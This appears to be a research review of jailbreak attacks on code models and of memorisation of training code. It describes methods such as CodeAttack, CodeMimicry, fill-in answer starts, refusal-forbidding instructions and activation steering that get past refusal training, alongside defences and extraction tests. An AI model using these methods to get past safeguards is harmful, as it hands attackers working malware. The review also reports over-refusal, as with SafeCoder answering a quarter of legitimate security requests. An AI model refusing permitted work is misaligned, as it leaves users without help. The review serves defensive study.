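Jailbreaking a commercial tool probably gives an attacker little extra help in getting the kind of malware in these benchmarks. RMCBench's malicious code came from 392 popular public GitHub repositories, so anyone could have copied it. Some of it may even have been in a model's training data.

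To build the multi-file projects in JAWS-Bench, Saha and colleagues had an uncensored, openly available model write 182 complete malicious programs. All but two passed their checks, which included an outside malware service and a manual review. The researchers didn't run the programs, so it isn't known how many worked. The commercial models then had to restore one function that the researchers had removed. An attacker who wanted such a program could have used the uncensored model directly, without a jailbreak.

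Huang and colleagues treat a flag from existing scanners as a sign that the code is truly malicious, but a flag also means that defenders have some chance of catching the code.

However, copying malware from a repository takes some skill, and adapting it takes more. Saha and colleagues stress that their empty-folder test needs no knowledge of programming or security, and more than a quarter of the requests in that test produced harmful code that ran. This would matter most for people who couldn't have written the program themselves, but they would have trouble telling which programs work and would still have to get one onto a victim's machine. A skilled attacker could check and repair the output, and would mainly save time.

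None of these studies compared what people with and without the tool produced when given the same task, as a fair test would.

Jailbreaks may also matter more as models improve, because public code and uncensored models are a poor substitute for abilities that only the leading models have. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation that the security company Irregular carried out with OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 offensive security challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These challenges measure what a model can do when it cooperates, which is what a jailbreak could make available to an attacker.

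The developers treat those abilities as worth guarding. At first, OpenAI gave only a limited group access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but everyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

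## Why does refusal training weaken in code, and what strengthens it?

A model that refuses a question in a chat window may answer it inside a source file. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for such failures, and most later work on code starts from them. Each explanation points to a different remedy, so it matters how much of the problem in code each one explains.

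### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Developers train a model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues use the term "competing objectives" for cases where an attacker's request sets refusal against the other two goals. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to discuss kettles, and a user asks how to descale one and tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful agreement. Agreeing cheerfully is harmless, so the instruction training favours it. A refusal rarely follows a cheerful agreement in the training text, so the training to predict text then favours an answer.

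Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful prompts based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. The model answered seven prompts (22%) when told to start with an agreeable opening, and two (6%) when told to start with a neutral greeting. It answered eight (25%) when told to avoid the usual wording of a refusal, and none when those instructions were reversed. The sample is small, but the controls suggest that the content of the added words mattered, not just their presence.

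Cheng and colleagues' variable-name attack on Copilot created the same conflict by supplying the start of an answer, and the attack rarely worked without that start.

The other explanation is mismatched generalisation, which means that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than the model can handle. A model learns language from an enormous and varied corpus, but its refusal training uses far less varied examples, mostly in ordinary prose. It may therefore answer a request written in a form that it can read but that the refusal examples never covered. Wei and colleagues tested this with prompts encoded in Base64, which turns text into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

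Wei and colleagues argue that larger models won't solve either problem. The usual safety training penalises a model for drifting too far from its original text predictions, so the conflict between objectives is part of the method. Safety training also has to cover each new ability a model gains. They conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they call safety-capability parity. This is a problem for code completion, where the time limit favours small, fast filters.

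The two explanations are compatible, and the most successful attacks on GPT-4 drew on both, with success rates of up to 94%. Wei and colleagues couldn't look inside the commercial models, and they call their confirmation of the explanations indirect. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described them as a "prominent hypothesis".

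### Early evidence from code

*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of mismatched generalisation to code. The attack puts a harmful question in the data of an unfinished program and asks the model to fill in the answer, on the assumption that refusal training has covered little code. The paper tested 520 harmful requests on eight models, with GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of human evaluators 95% of the time.

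Ren and colleagues made three versions of the attack. The first left the question readable as an English sentence, the second broke it up, and the third broke it up further. Average success rose from 51% to 68% to 78% as the input looked less like natural language, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

However, success rose at both steps on only three of the eight models, Claude 2 and two versions of GPT-4. These three resisted the readable version best, answering 12% to 24% of the requests, but they answered 80% or more when the question was most broken up. On GPT-3.5, Claude Instant and CodeLlama-70B, the readable version worked at least as well as the others. Putting an English sentence inside a program was usually not enough to get past the stronger models' refusal training. It was enough for the weaker models, and further disguise only made the request harder for them to follow.

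Training on code may itself weaken refusal. CodeLlama-70B, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on code, answered 93% of the readable requests, while Llama-2-70B answered 40%. But the gap nearly vanished in the middle version (93% and 90%), and the two models probably also differed in their chat training, so training on code can't fully explain the difference.

Another test by Ren and colleagues fits the competing-objectives explanation better. Using 50 requests, they put a harmless sorting routine in front of the attack. The attack's success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude 2, although the routine did nothing to hide the question. When they put the same routine in front of a plain-text question, both models still refused every time. Ren and colleagues suggest that code training biases a model towards completing code, which can outweigh its caution.

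They also expected models to be less well protected in less common programming languages. With the readable version, switching from Python to Go raised the success rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%. Cheng and colleagues found that switching to Go also raised the success rate of the variable-name attack on Amazon Q, by 25 percentage points to 71.3%.

### CodeMimicry

Liang, Huang and Chen argue in *CodeMimicry* (September 2026) that the gap between coding ability and safety training has persisted, and they call it a "safety generalization lag". In their attack, a second model writes unfinished code that presents the harmful request as the purpose of an empty function, and rewrites the code after each failure. The attack exploits refusal training that was based mostly on prose.

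The attack succeeded on an average of 96.25% of 50 harmful requests across eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 chat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. It had up to five tries per request, and the first try worked 75.5% of the time. A second set of 70 requests gave almost the same average, but the success rate on Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 90% to 74%.

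GPT-5 chat judged the answers, and only a full score of 10 counted as a success. On a separate set of 300 answers, it agreed with four human experts about 90% of the time. Of the code in the successful answers, 97.1% ran without error, though a program that only prints text would also pass that test. All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable series have since appeared.

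The older CodeAttack, which Liang and colleagues ran for comparison, had an average success rate of only 28.25% on these models, and 4% to 6% on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 chat. Refusal training had evidently improved against CodeAttack's way of writing a request as code, but not enough to cover a new way, especially one that could adapt.

Two of Liang and colleagues' own tests make it less clear that the 96.25% result confirms mismatched generalisation, as they suggest it does. Their attack surrounds its code with a fixed instruction that, among other things, forbids refusals, which Wei and colleagues give as an example of competing objectives. On GPT-4o, removing the words against refusing cut success from 90% to 32%, and sending the code with no instruction gave 36%. The code alone therefore got past GPT-4o in about a third of cases, which is still a serious failure but a much smaller one.

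The other test removed comments and documentation text from the code before the model received it. The attack's success rate fell to between 20% and 26% on the three models tested, so most of the harmful meaning had been in the comments and documentation, in English sentences of the kind that refusal training is supposed to handle. Refusal training seems to weaken more because the model treats the request as a programming task than because the syntax is unfamiliar.

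Programming language made little difference to CodeMimicry's success. On Llama-3.3-70B, it succeeded on 96% to 98% of requests in Python, Julia, Go and Java, and needed the fewest tries in Python, the most common of the four. These results don't suggest that the attack works better in rarer languages, though a small advantage would be hard to see with success rates this close to 100%.

### Inside Llama-3-8B

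Liang and colleagues also looked for the failure inside Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model whose weights are public. Each layer of the model represents every token as a long list of numbers called an activation. The researchers took 50 attack prompts that the model had refused, 50 that had succeeded and 50 harmless pieces of code, and recorded the activation of the last token in each. The model uses this activation to choose the first token of its reply.

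For each group they averaged the activations, which gives a mean μ. The refusal direction v is the difference between two of these means, divided by its own length:

v = (μ_refused − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖

Dividing by the length, which the double bars denote, is called normalising. It leaves an arrow of length 1 that points from harmless code towards refused attacks. To project a group onto this arrow, one multiplies its mean by v, entry by entry, and adds up the results:

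S(group) = μ_group · v

The number S measures how far the group's average lies in the direction of refusal. In an invented example, activations have only two entries, the harmless mean is (1, 2), and the refused mean is (4, 6). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The harmless group projects to 2.2 and the refused group to 7.2. If the successful attacks average (2, 2), they project to 2.8, very close to harmless code.

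The definition of v guarantees the gap between 2.2 and 7.2, so the gap is not a finding. Liang and colleagues did learn where the successful attacks lie, because those attacks were not used to define v. The successful attacks stayed close to harmless code at every layer examined, while the refused attacks moved further and further towards refusal. The groups separated clearly from layer 16, about halfway through the model.

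Some separation was to be expected, because the last activation shapes the first word of the reply, and a refusal starts with different words from a piece of code. A projection also shows only that two things occur together. Liang and colleagues therefore changed the activations while the model was running, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + α · w

Here h is the original activation, α sets the strength of the push, and w is the normalised difference between refused and successful attacks. In Liang and colleagues' formula and results, w points towards refusal, although their text describes it as pointing from refusal towards success. As α increased, the model refused more of the attacks that had previously worked, and the effect was strongest near layer 16. When they steered prompts that the model had refused, it completed them with harmful content.

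Steering therefore adds causal evidence, because changing this part of the model's internal state changes whether it refuses. The main results do not include a comparison with an equally strong push in a random direction, which would show how specific the effect is. The analysis also cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since the projection could be low whether the model never recognised the harm in a request or recognised it but prioritised finishing the code. Researchers would need a separate measure of whether the model had recognised the harm to tell these apart.

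One model with 8 billion parameters is weak evidence about commercial systems, but Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, where steering was again most effective about halfway through, near layer 40. The result is therefore probably not a quirk of small models. However, both models come from Meta, and outside researchers can't run the same test on GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The attack works on all of them, which is consistent with a shared internal cause but doesn't prove one. The findings are even less certain to apply to Copilot's completion model, because GitHub trained it specially to fill gaps and surrounds it with filters.

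### What the defences cost

Ren and colleagues tested five general-purpose defences against CodeAttack in 2024, with little effect. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks a model's output for harmful content, lowered the attack's success rate by at most 8 percentage points. Rewording the input lowered it by up to 12 points. Three methods that randomly alter the input hardly helped, except on GPT-4, where they cut the rate from 86% to between 34% and 52%. These methods check the reply for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which GPT-4 tended to include even in harmful answers.

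Liang and colleagues tested a wider range of defences against CodeMimicry. They report attack success but not delay or wrongly refused requests, so the last column of the table below is inferred from how each defence works.

| Defence | Tested on | Attack success left | Extra work for each suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Eight models | 84–100% | A model scores the input |
| Llama Guard | Eight models | 76–92% | A second model reads the request and the reply |
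| SelfDefend | Eight models | 4–14% | A large second model reads the request |
| Comment filtering | Three models | 20–26% | Simple pattern matching |
| Extra safety training | Llama-3-8B | 62% | None |
| Representation Bending | Llama-3-8B | 38% | None |
| Circuit Breaker | Llama-3-8B | 8% | None |

A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It can catch attacks that rely on strange strings of characters, but CodeMimicry's input is fluent, well-organised code. Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to classify requests and replies as safe or unsafe, also missed most of the attacks.

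SelfDefend did far better by having GPT-4o check for harmful intent. This roughly fits safety-capability parity, since GPT-4o can understand the code it is checking. It is also the most expensive option in the table, and a call to a large general-purpose model would usually take longer than Copilot's whole response. SelfDefend needs only the request, so a tool could run the check while the completion model is working, but it would still have to hold back the suggestion until the check finished. Llama Guard, as tested here, can't start until the reply is complete.

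Filtering comments takes very little computing time, but it removes information that completion depends on. Developers often write a comment describing the function they want and wait for the tool to supply it. Deleting the comment would spoil the suggestion for them. Filtering would also do little against Cheng and colleagues' variable-name attack, which puts the request in a name that the program needs.

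The remaining defences change the model itself, so they add no delay. Circuit Breaker and Representation Bending retrain a model's internal activations so that harmful requests lead away from harmful output. After this training, attacks that had previously succeeded moved closer to the refused ones. Circuit Breaker cut the attack success rate from 90% to 8%, the best result in the table among defences that add no delay. That result comes from one small model and 50 requests, though, and a model trained to avoid harmful activations may also avoid legitimate security code that produces similar ones.

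Ordinary safety training on examples of the attack was much less effective. Liang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 500 CodeMimicry prompts and 100 harmless pieces of code, and the attack's success rate on new requests fell only from 90% to 62%. Wei and colleagues found limits to such targeted training in 2023. Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained against harmful role play, resisted every role-play attack, but some other attack worked for each of the 32 prompts. The model also refused a harmless request presented as role play.

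### Completion with a chat model's refusals

All of this assumes that the completion model has refusal training. Many completion tools use base models, which have learned to predict text but not to refuse. In *From Completion to Editing*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tried Cheng and colleagues' variable-name and split-request attacks on two such models, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-V3. Between 95% and 100% of the attacks worked.

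Chat models have refusal training, but they are bad at filling gaps in code. Zhang and colleagues address this by presenting completion as an edit. The model copies the lines around the gap and then writes a replacement for them, which is a task chat models can already do. With the chat versions of the same two models, attack success dropped to 13.8% and 20% on Qwen and to 5.5% and 7.1% on DeepSeek. Suggestions took about as long as with ordinary fill-in-the-middle.

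This is the most promising result for inline completion because it strengthens refusal without a second model or a noticeable delay. However, the chat models had refusal training and also no longer had to continue directly from the attacker's half-written answer. Either change could account for part of the drop.

The method has a cost in quality too. On one benchmark of completions that depend on several files, the Qwen base model reproduced the missing code exactly in 57.1% of cases, against 44.4% for the chat model using the edit format. A version that Zhang and colleagues trained specially for the format reached 57.6%, but their main safety comparison used the ordinary chat model. (Their figures for Copilot, 98.8% and 99.4%, should be ignored. They appear to be Cheng and colleagues' results for one attack in two programming languages, listed as if they were for two attacks.)

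### Sorting requests by risk

Cheng and colleagues propose using a fast keyword filter to sort incoming code into risk tiers, so that the tool can spend more time checking its output for the riskier tiers. If 5% of requests got a one-second check and the rest got a 20-millisecond check, the average delay would be only 69 milliseconds.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test the idea, and their own split request could land in the lowest tier and get the lightest check. Alarming words are also common in ordinary code, where programs "kill" processes and security software has functions named after the attacks it detects. Developers of such software would repeatedly wait the full second.

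*AlquistCoder*, by Kobza, Černý and colleagues, describes a similar system built at the Czech Technical University (CTU). It uses a small trained classifier instead of keywords to label each request as benign, sensitive or malicious. The system tells the coding model to refuse malicious requests politely. Sensitive requests get a short answer without detailed explanations, on the theory that a short answer is harder to misuse. This middle option improves on a plain filter because a wrongly suspected developer still gets some help.

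A second classifier then checks the code for security flaws, and the model rewrites anything that fails. To limit the delay, Kobza and colleagues allow at most two rewrites and return the second without checking it. The second classifier looks only for vulnerable code, so if the first one labels a jailbreak benign, nothing else checks for malicious intent. The system came second among the defenders in a 2025 competition, according to CTU's notice *AlquistCoder*. That rank reflects the whole system, including a specially trained coding model, so it can't show how much the sorting contributed.

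### Staying useful for legitimate security work

That competition was designed to penalize excessive refusal. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that five university teams built automated attackers and five built defended coding assistants, all based on the same 8-billion-parameter model. In every tournament, each attacker held 200 conversations with each defender, with up to five requests per conversation. The attacker won a conversation if it obtained vulnerable code or help with a cyberattack.

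A defender could win every conversation by refusing everything, so Sahai and colleagues also measured each defender's usefulness on separate tasks and cut its score sharply if it did worse than the original model. Three cybersecurity experts labelled each conversation in which automatic analysis had found no vulnerable code. Any code given in reply to a malicious request counted as a successful attack, even if the code was harmless, because this kept the experts' work manageable. This rule encouraged defenders to refuse, which the usefulness penalty counteracted.

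The rules allowed 45 seconds for a reply, more than 200 times Copilot's average response time. They also limited the supporting models to a combined 800 million parameters, so no team could compensate for a weak assistant with a much larger guard model.

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning defenders' method. They first taught a model to cite relevant safety rules before answering, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that were both safe and useful. Early on, the model learned to avoid writing insecure code by writing no code at all. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward in secure-coding tasks only for secure code and 0.8 for a refusal, so that refusing scored higher than writing vulnerable code but lower than solving the problem securely. They also included ordinary security questions in the training and penalised the model for declining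 to answer them.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model and compared the result with SafeCoder, an earlier way of training models to write secure code. All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better.

| Measure | Original model | SafeCoder | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code on the CodeLMSec benchmark | 39.6 | 97.9 | 98.4 |
| Safe replies to malicious requests from the tournament | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
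| Legitimate requests that look malicious, answered | 90.1 | 26.3 | 97.9 |
| Programming problems solved (HumanEval+) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.4 |

SafeCoder and PurpCode score almost the same on the two safety measures, but SafeCoder left the model answering only about a quarter of the legitimate requests, which would make it useless to a security team. PurpCode answered more of them than the original model did, so safer code doesn't have to come with more refusals.

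The table is weaker evidence that PurpCode defends against jailbreaks, because the original model already handled about 96% of the malicious requests safely, which left little to improve. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence by testing a larger version, with 32 billion parameters, against published jailbreaks. One attack that searches automatically for effective wording failed 95.7% of the time against PurpCode, but only 14.1% of the time against a Qwen model of the same size. However, the larger PurpCode answered 92.7% of the legitimate requests that look malicious, compared with 96.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

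PurpCode did worst against an attack spread over several turns, stopping 87.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4 stopped 95.1%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that used only single requests. In Kumar and Maple's study, Copilot's agent failed completely in long sessions. The competition's next round moved to agents and multi-step projects, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams*.

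PurpCode writes out a safety analysis before each answer, which is again too slow for inline completion. But its reward scheme doesn't depend on that analysis, and GitHub already trains its completion models with reinforcement learning. GitHub could add a score for harmful completions and another for wrongly withheld ones without slowing its suggestions.

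## How much of their training code do models memorise?

A developer can type an ordinary line of code and get back a continuation that the model memorised from somebody else's file. Refusal training doesn't teach the model to decline such a request, because the request isn't harmful. Published memorisation rates for code range from under 1% of functions to about half of a selected sample. Much of that range comes from differences in the code, prompts and matching rules that researchers chose.

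### The prefix-suffix test

Most studies use the same basic test. A researcher takes an example from the training corpus, splits it into a prefix and a suffix, gives the model the prefix and compares the output with the suffix. The example might be this invented function from a tea shop's website:

```python
def steep_minutes(tea):
    times = {"assam": 4, "sencha": 2,
             "harbour blend": 5.5, "aunt mo's": 11}
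    return times[tea]
```

Suppose the prefix ends after the second line. A model that never saw the file might guess the `return` line, but it would have little chance of guessing the 11 minutes. A model that writes out both remaining lines has probably memorised them.

Prefix and suffix lengths vary between studies. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, cite one study that used prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens with 50-token suffixes, and another that used 32 tokens for each. Very short suffixes inflate the results. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises earlier work for counting sequences so short that a model could have predicted them without memorising them.

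An attacker may not have the true prefix. To get the tea shop's timings this way, the attacker would need the opening lines of its file or something close to them. Some researchers therefore count a training passage as extracted if any prompt produces it, even an empty one. This definition covers more ways of getting the data, but the researcher has to search the whole corpus for matches and can't choose which passages the model produces.

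The true-prefix test is closer to what a code completion tool does, since the tool always sends the surrounding code. But the code studies described below gave their models only the text before the gap, while an inline tool also sends the text after it. The extra context might make extraction easier, but none of these studies tested whether it does.

### Exact and near-exact matches

Under an exact rule, every output token must match the suffix. If the model reproduces all the tea shop's timings but ends with `return times.get(tea)`, the test records a failure, even though the timings have leaked.

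A near-exact rule allows some differences between the output and the suffix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures these differences by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the output into the suffix. An output counts as a match if its edit distance is within a chosen limit. For OLMo 2 32B, tested on the same Wikipedia text under both rules, the share of extractable passages rose from 1.42% with the exact rule to 2.57% with the near-exact rule.

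The right rule for counting code as memorised depends on the harm being studied. A study of credentials needs exact matches, because a password with one wrong character is useless to a thief. A study of copyright can't rely on exact matches alone because, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, a copy doesn't have to be identical to infringe.

Many code studies use BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short runs of tokens two passages share. A moderate score is weak evidence of memorisation in code, because any two Python files share many brackets and keywords.

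### Repeated attempts

Most tests use greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most probable next token and so gives the same output each time it gets the same prompt. Many commercial models instead choose at random among the likely tokens, so repeating a prompt can extract memorised code that the first attempt missed.

If one attempt yields the suffix with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of getting the suffix at least once is:

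1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model completes the tea shop's function correctly in 1% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it is about 95%.

Even a 1% probability of producing a 50-token suffix is high, because the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 91% on average. If each correct token had a probability of 50%, the model would produce the whole suffix about once in a quadrillion attempts.

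A greedy test can miss a suffix that the model is quite likely to produce. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, the greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of a 50-token suffix. The next correct token was the model's second choice, so greedy decoding chose a different one and never returned to the original text. With random sampling, the same model produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time. At that rate, the chance of producing it at least once in ten attempts is about 83%.

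Combining sampling with a rule that accepts near-exact matches raises the figure again. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy output was slightly wrong, so the standard test would not count the passage as memorised. But the model had a 14.3% probability of producing the exact continuation, and a 35.8% probability of producing either that or one of two near-exact versions.

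An attacker who collects 100 outputs still has to recognise the right one. Hayes and colleagues note that people can check some secrets elsewhere, such as a card number. But nobody outside the tea shop could confirm the 11 minutes. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but VS Code's extension reuses stored suggestions where it can, so typing the same prefix 100 times may not produce 100 separate attempts.

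### Two early studies of code

Two research groups published the first large measurements of code memorisation at the same software engineering conference in April 2024. The models they studied are small by current standards, but the study designs still influence research in the field.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, measured memorisation in CodeParrot, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters that its developers trained on about 50 GB of Python. They prompted it with only the start-of-text marker and collected 20,000 outputs of up to 512 tokens. They then searched the outputs for passages of at least six lines that were identical to passages in the training corpus, and found 40,125 different ones. About 57% of the outputs contained memorised text.

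The figure of 40,125 is a count of passages, not a share of the corpus, and it grows with the number and length of the outputs. Allowing 1,024 tokens per output raised it to 61,787. Generating ten million outputs of the original length gave more than 8 million passages, though each new batch added fewer than the last.

Much of this material was harmless. In a random sample of 381 passages, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, the lines that load other code. But a scanner also found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys in the outputs that matched the training corpus.

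Yang and colleagues also prompted the model with the opening lines of functions from files it hadn't trained on, which is closer to how developers use a completion tool. With these prompts, another sample of 381 passages contained 32 with error handling, up from 9, and 33 with conditional statements, up from 14.

Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, used true prefixes and a sample chosen to be extractable. They cut 150-token passages from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub, gave the first 100 tokens of each to CodeGen-2B-Mono, and kept 1,000 passages whose last 50 tokens it reproduced exactly. They then tested a range of models on these passages, prompting each model with only the 50 tokens immediately before the last 50.

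The largest model, CodeGen-16B-Mono, reproduced 47.1% of the suffixes. This figure, the study's best known, does not measure the share of the whole corpus that the model had memorised, because the researchers had already discarded every passage that the smaller model failed to complete.

CodeGen-2B-Mono completed only 30.3% of the 1,000 passages from a 50-token prefix, although by design it had completed all of them from 100 tokens. The weights and suffixes were the same both times, so the model had still memorised the remaining passages, but the shorter prefix did not elicit them.

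The test can also miss a memorised passage when the same prefix occurs in several files. If the same 50 tokens of licence text are followed by different code in different projects, a model may reproduce one project's code perfectly and still fail the test because the researcher expected another's. Al-Kaswan and colleagues couldn't rule this out, since they didn't have every model's training corpus.

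Reading BLEU scores, which measure near-exact matches, as memorisation rates would greatly overstate how much GPT-Neo and CodeGen-16B-Mono memorised. GPT-Neo, a model mainly for ordinary text, had an average BLEU score of 0.45 but reproduced only 5.8% of the suffixes exactly. CodeGen-16B-Mono had an average BLEU score of 0.80.

### Newer measurements

Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, tested StarCoder2, a family of models with a public training corpus. They drew 1,000 Java passages, each with more than three duplicates in the corpus, and prompted the models with prefixes of up to 250 tokens. The 15-billion-parameter model reproduced 54.9% of what they call the extractable data. This sample was also selected for duplication, so the figure measures something similar to the earlier 47.1%.

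Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, found far lower rates with a different selection of functions. They tested four open models on functions in up to five programming languages and used another model to keep only functions with meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules. This removed much of the boilerplate that models reproduce most easily. They counted a BLEU score of at least 0.75 as a near-exact match.

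OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions, but an earlier version of the model, saved before it trained on that set, already produced 1.2%. About 25 of the 5,000 functions (0.5%) were reproduced by the later version but not the earlier one. This share measures counterfactual memorisation, and it ranged from 0.3% to 1.0% across the models and languages.

These rates probably underestimate how much the models had memorised in total. The earlier version had trained on some of the same code, or on closely related code, so the subtraction also removes matches that the earlier version had memorised.

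| Study | Model and sample | Prompt | What counts as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | CodeParrot, 20,000 outputs | Start marker only | Six identical lines | 57% of outputs |
| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | CodeGen-16B-Mono, duplicated passages that a related model had completed | 50 tokens of true prefix | 50 identical tokens | 47.1% of passages |
| Salerno and colleagues | StarCoder2-15B, passages with more than three duplicates | Up to 250 tokens of true prefix | The 50-token suffix | 54.9% of extractable data |
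| Meeus and colleagues | OLMo-3-32B, Python functions with meaningful logic | The function's first line and up to 250 tokens of context | BLEU of at least 0.75 | 1.6% of functions, 0.5% after comparison |

The 57% is a share of outputs, while the other figures are shares of training examples, so the last column can't be used to rank the four models. A company that wants to know its own risk would have to choose prompts its users could plausibly type and decide which matches would hurt it. Lemley and Cooper likewise argue that broad statements about memorisation can't hold for all models.

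None of these studies tested Copilot. Its optional filter for public code would stop many of the longer matches, because 50 tokens of code often exceed 150 characters.

### Why models memorise some code and not the rest

A model learns to end functions with a `return` line from many thousands of examples, so the pattern doesn't come from any particular file. It can learn that aunt Mo's tea takes 11 minutes only from copies of the tea shop's function, and a single copy will usually have too little effect to show in the output.

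There is strong evidence linking duplication in the training data to memorisation. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between how often a passage occurred in the corpus and how often CodeParrot produced it. They included only passages that CodeParrot produced at least once, so the figure doesn't show how many duplicated passages it never produced. Meeus and colleagues also included code that the model didn't reproduce. Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced near-exactly had an average of 4.76 near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 0.22 for functions that it reproduced neither in text nor in behaviour.

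Training repeatedly on the same file has a similar effect to duplicating it. CodeGen-16B-Mono is a version of CodeGen-16B-Multi with extra training on Python. It reproduced 47.1% of Al-Kaswan and colleagues' passages, compared with 29.7% for the Multi version. They estimate that the Mono models could have trained on some files three times. The comparison somewhat favours the Mono models, because the researchers used a smaller Mono model to pick the passages.

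Larger models memorise more. Among the CodeGen-Mono models, the rate rose from 10.1% at 350 million parameters to 30.3% at 2 billion and 47.1% at 16 billion. The largest model also reproduced 93% of the passages that the smallest had reproduced. Larger models are also better at guessing, which could explain part of the increase. Meeus and colleagues allowed for much of this by comparing with an earlier version, and they still found rates up to 50% lower in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model than in the 32-billion-parameter one.

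The type of content also matters, though the studies seem to disagree about its effect. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) further trained six code models on new Python repositories. The models memorised licences far more often than anything else, although only about 21 of the 3,000 test passages were licences. The odds of memorisation rose with a passage's frequency (odds ratios of 3.17 across broad types of content and 8.91 across types of code) and fell with its complexity, measured by how poorly it compressed (0.60 and 0.38 respectively).

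Al-Kaswan and colleagues found high rates of memorisation for dictionaries and similar data, which are full of arbitrary details. CodeGen-16B-Mono reproduced 69% of these passages and 44% of ordinary code. The gap was wider for the smallest CodeGen-Mono model, which reproduced 38% and 6%.

Both patterns make sense if a model can reproduce a passage either by predicting it from general patterns or by storing it. Licences and import statements are repetitive, so a model can often predict the next words, and it also has many chances to store them. A table of tea timings has no general pattern to learn, so a model that reproduces it must have stored it or copied it from the request. Every file in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' sample had at least five duplicates, which gave the models a chance to store even arbitrary data.

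Rare code is therefore less likely to leak on average, but its owner can't rely on that, because earlier research cited by Al-Kaswan and colleagues found unusual examples especially vulnerable. Even a 1% rate matters if that 1% includes a company's pricing formula.

The matching rule affects which content appears risky. Catal and colleagues took five samples per prompt and counted both exact and near-exact matches. Control-flow code, such as loops and conditions, mostly appeared in slightly altered form. Counting only exact matches would have missed most of it and made it seem that models memorise mainly licences.

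### Frontier models and SWE-bench Verified

Developers of frontier models rarely publish their training corpora, so outsiders can't properly sample them for the prefix-suffix test. Some of the best recent evidence comes from a benchmark that OpenAI stopped using.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public Python projects. Each problem gives a model a bug report or feature request and the project's code, and hidden tests check the model's change. The project developers' original change serves as the reference solution. OpenAI said in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other model developers to do the same.

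OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found that 59.4% had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the tasks and solutions.

The first sign of memorisation was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the web framework Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model used what it remembered in the course of ordinary work, without anyone trying to extract it.

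OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had the reference solution and could adapt its questions over 15 turns, including by supplying the start of an answer. This method is extraction with any prompt. All three models reproduced reference solutions or exact details of the task text for some tasks.

A questioner that knows the answer may reveal it in the prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports that when the prompt already contains the text, capable models reproduce it just as readily even if they never trained on it. OpenAI had a second judge check the strongest cases for such hints, and its staff reviewed the examples it published.

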